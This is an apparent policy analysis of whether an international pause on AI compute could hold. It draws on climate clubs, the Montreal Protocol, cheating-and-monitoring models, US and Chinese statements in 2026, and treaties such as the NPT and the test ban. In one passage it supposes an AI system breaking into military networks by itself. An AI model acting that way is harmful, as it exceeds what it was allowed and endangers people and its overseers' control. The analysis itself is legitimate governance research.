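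### Nordhaus's climate club

Penalties from outside a treaty can change whether states join it. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed that countries with a minimum price on carbon emissions put a uniform tariff on all imports from countries without one. He divided the world into 15 regions and tested four carbon prices with tariffs from zero to 10 percent.

No region joined without a tariff. In a separate test, the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty with no trade penalties, collapsed in every simulation. At a price of $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, every region joined once the tariff reached about 2 percent. At $50, a 5 percent tariff secured more than 90 percent of the possible gains. At $100, even high tariffs brought in few regions.

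In one example, all the other rich countries have joined at $25 and the United States is deciding whether to follow. Joining would cost it $8.2 billion a year with no tariff, but with a 4 percent tariff it would gain $44.1 billion a year, partly because it would collect tariffs from countries that stayed out. The tariff makes joining worth about $52 billion a year more to the United States.

The club fails at a carbon price of $100 because the cost of cooperating rises steeply with the carbon price, while the penalty for staying out does not. This is a bad sign for a soft pause, which would cut computing power by 90 to 99 percent. With every region taking part, a $25 carbon price would cut emissions by 18 percent and a $100 price by 72 percent. The $52 billion is only about a third of 1 percent of American GDP in 2011, the base year for Nordhaus's figures. That amount would hardly matter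 to a great power that saw AI as the key to lasting military dominance.

Nordhaus also assumed that outsiders would not retaliate and that members would profit from the tariffs they imposed. Neither assumption would hold for an embargo on chips or chipmaking machines, because the United States and China would both retaliate and the seller would lose its best customers. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Barrett warned that strong trade restrictions "may lack credibility and legitimacy". A threat to withhold Dutch machines from Intel would lack credibility because everyone would know how much it would hurt ASML.

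Both models fail if one winner could take everything. A free rider on a climate treaty gets cleaner air at the members' expense, but the members are still better off than without a treaty. An outsider in an AI race could use the members' restraint to defeat them. Suppose the great power in the first table considers defeat as bad as a catastrophe. The 30-point better chance of winning it gets by staying out is then worth 600 instead of 90, so it will join only if joining lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 30 points, and trade hardly affects its decision.

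Trade matters again if a lead in AI is worth much less, as Bauschard suspects. If a win were worth only a tenth of a year's output, the gain from racing would be 3, and the trade loss and membership benefits would outweigh it even for a state with no fear of AI.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best example of a treaty that used trade penalties and brought in nearly every country. It restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, most importantly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and the cleaning of electronics. Rich countries first agreed to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs by 1998, and later agreed to end almost all of it by the end of 1995.

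Members of the Montreal Protocol banned imports of the main CFCs from non-members in 1990 and exports to them in 1993, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). They also agreed to ban imports of refrigerators, air conditioners and some other products containing CFCs. The treaty raised the possibility of also banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics. Members dropped that idea in 1993, after experts found that detecting the traces would cost far more than it was worth.

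The threat may have worked anyway. South Korea could probably have made all the CFCs it needed, but it exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and staying out put its American and European markets at risk. It joined in 1992. A coalition for a pause would face a similar detection problem. It could stop imports of chips and perhaps of AI services, but it could not tell which cars or medicines foreign companies had designed with AI.

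China and India refused to sign the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and penalties did not persuade them to join. They used few CFCs then, but by 1989 China had twelve factories making them and India had four, and both countries expected demand to grow rapidly. They wanted rich countries to pay for the change. In London in June 1990, members agreed to create a fund with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million to cover China and India.

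*Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger 2010) dates China's and India's decisions to sign to that month. China formally joined in 1991 and India in 1992. China wanted to keep its exports competitive and get the new technology. India was more reluctant because it feared depending on foreign chemicals and resented paying for a problem rich countries had caused, but it wanted the money and feared the trade penalties.

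The OECD considers the fund critical to bringing in China and India. Once they had joined, so little of the world market remained outside that the trade penalties gave almost every other country a strong reason to join too.

Developing countries also gave up little at first by joining, because they had ten more years than rich countries to comply. Between 1986 and 1994, China's consumption of the main restricted chemicals nearly doubled and India's nearly tripled. A compute pause of one or two years could not include a ten-year grace period, because any country given one could keep racing throughout the pause with the coalition's permission.

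### What a computing pause lacks

CFCs could be replaced. In October 1986, almost a year before the Montreal Protocol was signed, the American manufacturer DuPont announced that alternatives could be on sale within five years if companies had the right incentives. Many alternatives proved cheaper than expected. Texas Instruments redesigned its production so that circuit boards needed less cleaning, and saved more than $300,000 a year.

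Computing power has no comparable substitute in a frontier training run. Even under a cap that spared everyday use, developers and governments would go without the more powerful systems they are racing to build.

Industry support for phasing out CFCs came more easily because companies like DuPont could sell the replacements. American firms had argued that giving up CFCs would be slow and costly, but their CFC sales were only about $500 million a year. Nvidia would have no replacement to sell for the chips a pause kept idle. Some AI developers favor common limits, as Amodei and Pachocki have said, but they would lose much of their business if a soft pause switched off the chips that serve their customers.

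The United States had also acted first, banning CFCs in most spray cans in 1978 and then proposing international controls, starting with the use it had already given up. If it led other countries into an AI pause, it would give up more than any of them.

No country could have used CFCs to dominate the others, so a government that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol stood to gain only money, and a modest fund could match that. Pfluger doubts that the treaty is a good model even for other environmental problems, because few of them allow both affordable payments and a believable threat of sanctions. A compute pause would allow neither if a great power thought it could win the AI race.

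### Why members leave

A member may leave because it fears that another is cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. In the model, a follower that secretly resumes work needs 12 months to reach the point where the leader stopped, because it has less to copy as it gets closer. The leader therefore has 12 months to discover the cheating and restart its own work.

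In Gan's illustrative units, each country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 1.0 in an open race, and 3.2 if it cheats without the other responding in time. If inspectors would uncover cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, and the other country has *w* months to respond, honesty pays when

*m* ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / *w* ≈ 0.383 / *w*.

If a follower that cheats needs 12 months to catch up, a 32 percent chance of detecting it in time is enough to sustain the agreement. But monitoring costs money, and neither country will pay more for it than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. Chips accumulate during the pause, so a follower that cheats can catch up faster, in 8.6 months after one year of pause and 5.7 months after two. After 18.9 months of pause, catching up takes less than 6.9 months, and adequate monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost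 of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months. If the cost doubles, the countries never reach an agreement.

A one-year soft pause would end in time, but a two-year one would not. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and assumed that computing power doubles every six months throughout, so a pause that also stopped chip deliveries could last longer. But Gan's condition only makes cheating a bad bet on average. Even with all the monitoring the two countries would pay for, a follower that cheated from the first day would have about a 51 percent chance of going undetected for a full year. A government that expected defeat to be permanent would probably not accept those odds.

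An authorization scheme could make this fear worse. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), if an agreement only verifies what chips are doing, a country that catches its rival cheating can restart at once. If the agreement restricts the chips themselves, a rival that has secretly learned to bypass the restrictions can pull ahead while the honest country is still trying to unlock its own chips. AI Frontiers is more optimistic about detection and compares hiding a training run from on-site inspectors to getting a plane off a runway without air traffic control noticing. The comparison is plausible for a large run in a declared data center, but less so for a run at a site the inspectors do not know about.

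When one country is close to a breakthrough, both it and its rival have a reason to leave. The country that is close expects to gain more from racing, and its rival is afraid to wait. If the great power in the first table came to believe that racing would improve its chance of winning by 60 percentage points instead of 30, it would join only if joining lowered the risk by 8.8 points instead of 4.3. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, which leaves little time to respond to cheating. A false report of a breakthrough would also give the other government a reason to leave if it believed the report.

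Finally, an outside power can draw members away one at a time by offering them a better deal. Nordhaus describes three countries that share a gain of 300 equally, under rules that let a majority make an agreement. Two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and someone can then outbid that offer. He avoided this problem in his climate club by ruling out payments between members. The Montreal Protocol paid some of its members and survived, but no great power was offering them more to leave.

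The chipmaking state in the first table gains a net 1.5 percent of GDP by joining, so an offer of investment or tariff relief worth 2 percent would reverse its decision. Making that offer to South Korea would cost the United States only about 0.1 percent of its own GDP. The next member would then be cheaper to win over, because a smaller coalition has less trade to withhold from countries that leave.

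## What Washington and Beijing have said and done about an AI pause

Whether a great power would join a pause depends largely on how dangerous it thinks AI is and how much it hopes to gain by racing. By early December 2026, the American and Chinese governments had both acknowledged AI's risks and agreed to hold talks about them, but neither had offered to limit its own AI development.

### Washington's objection to international control

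The second Trump administration has opposed international control of AI from the start. In February 2025 it declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, where Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. That September, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. An authorization scheme would give signing bodies that kind of control, so the administration would have to abandon this position to join one.

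Trump's tone has changed more than US policy has. On September 13, 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Castillo and Chan's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The next day he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In early November he told reporters that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. That condition is close to Amodei's, and a pause that bound China equally could in principle meet it.

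On November 19, Trump spoke to foreign leaders in Shenzhen at the summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies. He said AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then said the United States would not allow rules that "control and stifle" it.

Reports of the speech disagree about one word. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) quotes Trump as opposing "any form of robust regulation", as does IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House press pool reports. But Europa Press's *Trump rechaza cualquier "regulación globalista" sobre la IA* (2026) says he rejected "globalist" regulation. If he said "robust", he was rejecting strict rules of any kind, but if he said "globalist", he may still accept American rules like the guardrails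 he had mentioned two weeks earlier. Either way, he would not let foreign bodies switch off American chips.

American voters are more worried about AI than their president is. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64 percent of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These results suggest that a president could slow AI without losing much support. They are weaker evidence that voters would support a soft pause, which would take away AI services that many of them use.

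### The September slowdown pledges

Two of Amodei's competitors, xAI head Elon Musk and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, quickly said they agreed with his essay, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies asked in a signed statement for tools to pace AI research that AI systems carry out themselves.

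These were statements of support, and nobody could have checked whether the companies were keeping to them. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment write that the companies had not agreed what a slower pace meant. It could mean limiting what models can do, how companies use their computing power, or how they divide resources between serving customers and building new systems. The companies would also have to let somebody verify compliance, such as outside evaluators, a government agency or each other. Singer calls the science of verification "nascent".

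Leicht says the companies would then need the government to remove legal barriers to coordination, bind any company that refused to take part, and eventually extend the arrangement abroad. Some people think the president could instead use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating. Leicht also doubts that Congress will act in time. So the administration might be able to block even a voluntary American slowdown, well before anyone asked it to sign an international agreement.

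Singer points out that the companies and the government still work closely together, especially on national security. That gives the companies some influence in Washington. But it also means American security agencies increasingly rely on the systems a soft pause would shut down, which gives them a reason to oppose one.

### What Beijing objects to, and what it proposes

Beijing rejected the September appeal within two days. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" because it recommended chip controls.

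The timing was bad because, a few days earlier, the FBI and two other American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy American models. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said the United States wanted a monopoly on AI. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Castillo and Chan that Beijing's obvious question was what cooperation would consist of if Washington wanted help with safety while restricting China's access to computing power.

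Chinese officials acknowledge that AI poses risks. The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Xi said in Washington in September that AI must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). He urged the two countries to work together on AI security risks when he met Trump in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Singer thinks that Beijing's rejection of a slowdown reflects its rivalry with the United States and is probably not permanent. It could change if Chinese companies began to see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

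China also supports international AI governance in principle. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for AI cooperation, which China offered to host in Shanghai. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

These proposals are mainly about spreading AI. At the APEC summit, Xi called the digital economy and AI "the engines of innovation-driven growth", urged wider adoption and announced $20 million for APEC cooperation. An organization that poorer countries had joined to get more AI would be a strange place to sign a pause agreement, and Washington would probably not trust one based in Shanghai. Beijing also risks little by supporting global governance while the United States is blocking it. Still, China's position leaves room to negotiate,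 because Beijing objects to the terms on offer rather than, as Washington does, to international control itself.

### Three summits

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. In Beijing in May, they agreed to start government talks on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) noted that these would be the first such talks under Trump. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded that the summit produced few major new deals and left the strategic competition unchanged.

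During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, as Wu reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Xinhua's announcement still called it artificial intelligence. A pause agreement would need much more precise shared definitions, since inspectors would have to know which chips and training runs it covered.

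The third meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19, lasted an hour. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second version is much narrower, because it would let AI make smaller decisions, such as picking individual targets during a battle.

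The pledge builds on one from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen version extends the idea to other military action. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the pledge will work. It would be hard to verify, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer considered an AI system's recommendation or simply approved it.

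The pledge also does not limit how AI is built, so both armed forces could keep it while training ever larger models. The leaders also discussed superintelligence without defining it, and agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Neither the discussion nor the agreement commits a government to stop a particular training run.

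Bessent said competition between the two countries would not affect the military pledge. In the same interview, he said American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. An administration that sees its country's lead as a safety measure will tend to see a pause as dangerous.

### What the governments have done

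Governments can promise to talk more easily than they can adopt rules that require sacrifices. The table compares the main joint commitments with the rules each government has issued or drafted.

| Step | Kind | Whose AI development it limits |
|---|---|---|
| AI talks and incident channel, September 2026 | Joint commitment | Nobody's |
| Human involvement in military decisions, November 2026 | Joint commitment | Nobody's |
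| American ban on selling China chips better than the H200 | Rule in force | China's |
| American licenses for renting chips to Chinese companies abroad, November 2026 | Rule in force | China's |
| Chinese export controls on 23 AI technologies, October 2026 | Draft | Foreign users' |

The Chinese export controls are the only rules in the table still in draft. On October 16, China proposed restricting exports of 23 technologies, including some for AI models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, though foreigners could still use it through a website or app. The draft exempts technology already published in open-source releases or papers. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk reported that companies must register exports of the listed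 technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

During a pause, such controls could help China stop its companies from assisting forbidden projects abroad. MIRI's draft agreement would require something similar of its members. But the controls would not slow research inside China, and they exempt published models, whose files spread most easily.

Washington might offer to relax its chip controls if China joined a pause, but it is uncertain how much China would value that offer. Bessent reported "a paucity of orders" for the H200 and said China was trying to build its own chips, although he thought it was many years behind. AI Frontiers had earlier reported Chinese orders for more than two million H200s. Both accounts could be right if companies wanted the chips and Beijing later discouraged them from buying. In that case, high-bandwidth memory might be a better offer, because Chinese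 negotiators asked for it in 2025.

American politics has also made such an offer harder. Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. Huang had been an influential voice in the White House on China and AI policy, according to Business Standard, and his departure encouraged members of Congress who want stricter export controls. Analysts told CNA for *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) that the new chip restrictions could strain the improved relationship. The two countries' trade truce expires on January 10, 2027, and Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

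Given this record, the United States is very unlikely to join an authorization scheme while Trump is president. China is unlikely to join one designed in Washington, and somewhat more likely to consider one that bound both countries equally and eased the chip controls. Chinese leaders have not said they would accept even those terms.

### Whether a serious incident would lead to a deal

Many supporters of a pause expect governments to act only after AI has done serious harm. Some groundwork for a deal already exists. The two presidents have met often, their governments have agreed on a channel for discussing incidents, and several leading American developers say they want a slower pace. An accident could also give Beijing the evidence that Singer thinks might change its position. In the earlier example of a great power deciding whether to join, the government races if it thinks joining would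 lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, but joins if it thinks the figure is five. A frightening accident could plausibly raise its estimate from one point to five.

The Cold War precedent is somewhat encouraging. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, and two months later they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. But they did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972. A compute pause is more like the missile agreement, because each country would have to restrict something it relied on for its security. The closest equivalent to the hotline is the AI incident channel, which Washington and Beijing have already agreed to without a catastrophe to prompt them.

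An incident could also make racing more attractive. If an AI system broke into military networks by itself, the break-in would frighten both governments, but they would also see what such a system could do to an enemy. In the same example, if the incident doubled what the government expected to gain by racing, a five-point reduction in risk would no longer be enough to make it join the pause.

Each government's response would depend largely on whom it blamed. If a Chinese model caused the harm, Washington could cite it as proof that Chinese AI was dangerous and tighten the chip controls. If an American model did, Beijing could say that American companies should stop first. Smaller failures have not yet been enough to bring about a pause. Leicht wrote in September that safety measures kept failing and that incidents inside AI companies were piling up. Later that month, the two governments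 agreed to set up a channel for discussing incidents.

The best chance of a deal would probably come after an accident that harmed both countries, had a clear cause, and could as easily have started in either country's laboratories. Even then, the first agreement would probably cap large training runs and use inspectors to check compliance, because chips with secure modules are unlikely to be in general use before mid-2032. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a later president would decide whether the United States joined a full authorization scheme.

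## How treaties have fared with a great power outside

A later president might refuse too, and other governments would then have to decide whether to start a pause without the United States. Governments have faced similar decisions before. Nearly every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, but five other treaties have spent years with at least one great power outside. Two deal with nuclear weapons, and the others with landmines, greenhouse gases and the prosecution of atrocities.

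How much a great power's absence mattered depended largely on the treaty's aim. For some aims, each member's effort helps whatever other countries do. A country that clears its minefields, for example, saves lives even if its neighbor doesn't. Other aims fail if one capable country refuses to cooperate. Health officials could not eradicate smallpox while any country still had outbreaks.

If *b*₁ to *b*ₙ are the efforts of *n* countries, the result is

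*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ for a cumulative aim, and

min(*b*₁, *b*₂, …, *b*ₙ) for a weakest-member aim.

Suppose ten countries can each contribute up to the same amount. If nine contribute fully and one contributes nothing, a cumulative treaty achieves 90 percent of what it could, while a weakest-member treaty achieves nothing. Most real treaties fall somewhere between.

| Treaty | Great powers outside | What members achieved | How outsiders behaved | Could it succeed without them? |
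|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | China and France until 1992 | Kept the number of nuclear-armed countries to nine | Both joined after 22 years | Largely |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | United States, China and Russia have not ratified or have revoked | A global monitoring network | No confirmed tests since 1996 | Only while they choose not to test |
| Ottawa landmine treaty | United States, China, Russia | Destroyed over 55 million mines | The United States held back for decades, Russia did not | Partly |
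| Kyoto Protocol | United States | Met their own targets | Little change | No |
| International Criminal Court | United States, China, Russia | A few convictions | The United States helped with some cases and punished the staff over others | Partly |

### Landmines, emissions and atrocities

In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Ottawa treaty, which bans antipersonnel mines, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The United States stayed out, partly because its forces relied on mines in South Korea. Even so, it mostly followed the treaty's terms for a long time. It stopped exporting the mines in 1992, and in the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War it used them only once, on a small scale. Then in November 2024 it approved sending them to Ukraine.

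Russia, which is outside the Mine Ban Treaty, has laid mines across Ukraine, and five of its neighbors have responded by leaving the treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland left first, and Poland's exit took effect on February 20, 2026. Finland now plans to acquire one million mines (Overton, *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines*, 2026). Mines killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026).

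Even when each country's compliance adds to a treaty's benefits, a hostile power outside the treaty can do more than withhold its own contribution. It can also lead members to leave. Finland and Poland, which chose to leave the landmine ban, had joined only in 2012, when Russia seemed less threatening. The treaty still protects people in most of the world, because countries far from Russia have had little reason to leave. Distance would not protect countries in the same way during a compute pause, since a country with much better AI could threaten others anywhere.

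The Ottawa treaty also limits withdrawal when members most want to leave. If a country is at war when its six months' notice runs out, it remains bound until the war ends. Ukraine has responded by declaring the treaty "suspended", which Canada, the United Nations and legal experts say it cannot do. A pause agreement could copy the clause, but a government that feared for its survival would probably ignore it.

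The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrial countries to limit their greenhouse gas emissions between 2008 and 2012. The United States signed it but never ratified it, so it was not legally bound by its limit. China joined, but as a developing country it had no limit to meet. Canada promised to cut its emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level but let them rise well above that level. It announced its withdrawal in December 2011 and left a year later, which spared it the cost of buying credits to make up the difference, and it faced no penalty.

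The countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol met their targets, though some bought credits to do so, and part of the reductions came from the collapse of Soviet-era industry. World carbon dioxide emissions still rose by more than half between 1990 and 2012. The members' cuts helped, but emissions elsewhere grew by far more. Total compute could likewise keep growing under a partial pause if members switched off their chips while an outsider kept adding more.

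The International Criminal Court, which opened in 2002, prosecutes genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. It has more than 120 member countries, and by the end of 2025 it had convicted fewer than a dozen people of these crimes. The United States, which is not a member, has cooperated when a case suited it. In 2005 it let the UN Security Council refer atrocities in Darfur to the court, and in 2011 it voted to refer Libya.

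The United States has also punished the court's staff. The first Trump administration sanctioned the chief prosecutor in 2020 over an investigation that covered American forces in Afghanistan, and President Biden lifted those sanctions the next year. Trump imposed new ones in February 2025, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. By the end of that year, the administration had sanctioned eight judges and three prosecutors. Sanctions freeze a person's American assets and bar American companies from serving them. Some judges said they had lost their credit cards and online accounts.

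The International Criminal Court has kept working without the United States or China as members. In March 2025 it took custody of Rodrigo Duterte, a former president of the Philippines, over killings allegedly committed before his country left the court in 2019. Some of the court's own members have done more to weaken it. Mongolia hosted Vladimir Putin in 2024 and Hungary hosted Benjamin Netanyahu in 2025, and neither country made the arrest that its membership required.

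The signing bodies in an authorization scheme would be open to the same kind of pressure, with worse consequences. Buterin's design needs all three signatures, so a United States that had never joined could stop the coalition's chips by sanctioning one body's engineers, banks and software suppliers until it could no longer sign. American chips would keep running. The coalition would need signing bodies that could work without American companies, or a rule that let it replace a disabled body quickly.

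### Two nuclear treaties

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids other members from acquiring them. Two of the five, China and France, did not join until 1992. France said from the start that it would behave as if it had signed. China denounced the treaty, and American officials concluded that China had helped Pakistan with its bomb program in the 1980s. The treaty could work without China and France because it mainly aimed to stop new countries from getting the bomb, and these two already had it.

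North Korea did more damage by leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It joined in 1985, gave notice of withdrawal in 1993, and suspended that notice a day before the required three months ran out. In January 2003 it resumed its withdrawal and claimed that only one day of notice remained. It tested its first bomb in October 2006. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) explains that the nuclear test ban treaty would require six months' notice. MIRI's draft treaty would require 12 months, but notice helps only if other countries can act in that time.

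President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. American security guarantees to countries such as Germany and Japan probably explain part of that, but *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* notes that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty generally gets some of the credit. One more nuclear power makes the world more dangerous, but the other members' restraint still has value. The treaty is therefore less fragile than a strict weakest-member treaty, which would have failed completely when North Korea built its first bomb.

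The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, but it has never entered into force because nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed the treaty but not ratified it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

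Supporters of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) built its monitoring system anyway. By July 2026, 188 countries had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026). CTBTO, which runs the monitoring, had certified 307 of 337 planned facilities. They detect explosions through the ground, the oceans and the air, and sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles and gases.

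Even countries that have not ratified the nuclear test-ban treaty help to run its monitoring system. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records a newly certified station in China and lists the United States among the countries that made voluntary contributions. The 2025 budget was about $139 million, a tiny fraction of the cost of a large AI data center. But money is getting tighter, as members had paid about 84 percent of their dues by the end of 2025, down from about 95 percent a year earlier.

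Countries have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. That is about 40 a year before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and fewer than one every two years since. The Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties* attributes the decline to a norm against testing. It cites the legal scholar Thomas Franck, who argued that powerful countries often obey rules nobody can enforce because they see those rules as legitimate. India, for instance, has not tested since 1998, although it rejects the treaty.

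The countries that had tested most also gave up fairly little by stopping. The United States had carried out more than half of all tests, so it had a great deal of data. The treaty also allows subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material without setting off a chain reaction, and the nuclear powers said these would let them keep confidence in their weapons. A leading AI developer has no comparable way to keep improving its models while it stops training them. So although the norm against nuclear tests has held, a similar one against large training runs might not.

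Nobody can demand an on-site inspection under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) until it enters into force. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) reports that in 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a very small nuclear test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. The seismic data are inconclusive, and inspectors cannot visit the site to check. Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis".

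The nuclear test ban survived six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. According to the Arms Control Association, an American test would probably lead other countries to test too. So the damage from one violation depends heavily on who commits it. A compute pause might survive a forbidden training run by a small country far from the AI frontier, but one by an American company would probably end it.

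A pause would also be harder to monitor from outside than nuclear testing. Seismic stations in other countries can detect a nuclear explosion in North Korea without the government's permission, but a training run produces no seismic waves, and satellite images of a data center do not show what its chips are computing.

### Which kind of treaty a pause would be

A pause meant to prevent superintelligence would fail if any country built it, and MIRI expects a single failure to be fatal. Partial membership would still improve the odds. Suppose three capable countries stay outside, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of building superintelligence in a given decade. The chance that none of them does is 0.9³, or 73 percent. It rises to 81 percent if one of them joins and complies, and to 90 percent if two do. But the ban has to hold in every decade, and even with only one such country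 outside, the chance of getting through 50 years is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. That supports MIRI's view that members must be able to stop any country that refuses to join.

Buying months is a more forgiving aim. Suppose members stop all progress for *P* months. An outsider starts *L* months behind them and continues at a fraction *v* of its normal speed. During the pause it makes *vP* months' worth of progress, and the first *L* months' worth only brings it level with the members. The most advanced AI is therefore delayed by

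*L* + (1 − *v*)*P* months, up to a maximum of *P*.

The next table applies this to a two-year pause, with China six months behind the United States and all other countries two years behind. The last column assumes that outsiders get no new chips. At the growth rates used earlier for an embargo, they would then progress at about 43 percent of their normal speed, through better algorithms alone.

| Outside the pause | Delay if outsiders keep getting new chips | Delay if they get none |
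|---|---|---|
| United States, with or without China | None | 14 months |
| China only | 6 months | 20 months |
| Only countries other than these two | 24 months | 24 months |

The figures in the last column are upper limits, because reaching them would require every supplier to take part, and China and the United States can both make some chips themselves. The middle column's entry for China is also too pessimistic if Chinese developers depend on copying American models.

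Under this aim, the outsider closest to the frontier sets the limit, as in a weakest-member treaty, but its absence shortens the delay rather than making the effort useless. Countries far behind hardly matter unless they supply chips or host data centers. A pause without China could still provide a useful delay. Without the United States, the embargo would have to produce all of the delay. A chip embargo also depends on its weakest member, because one major memory supplier that kept selling could undo much of it.

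The amount of computing power switched off is a poor measure of the delay, because the total grows with every member that joins. A coalition without the United States could report its 28 percent cut while the leading developers continued as before.

### Naming the countries that must join

A treaty's entry-into-force rule sets how many countries, or which ones, must ratify before it becomes binding. The five treaties used very different rules.

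| Treaty | Ratifications required | Time to enter into force |
|---|---|---|
| Ottawa landmine treaty | Any 40 countries | 15 months |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | United States, Soviet Union, Britain and 40 others | 20 months |
| International Criminal Court | Any 60 countries | 4 years |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 countries, including industrial ones with 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | 7 years |
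| Test-ban treaty | 44 named countries | Still waiting after 30 years |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty could take effect only after three named countries ratified it, which caused no trouble because all three wanted it. The test-ban negotiators also required ratification by India, which had already said it would not join. India objected that the treaty allowed subcritical experiments and set no timetable for nuclear disarmament. It had promised not to block other countries from adopting the treaty, but the ratification rule gave it a veto anyway. Its ambassador declared that India would not sign, "not now, not ever," while the rule remained.

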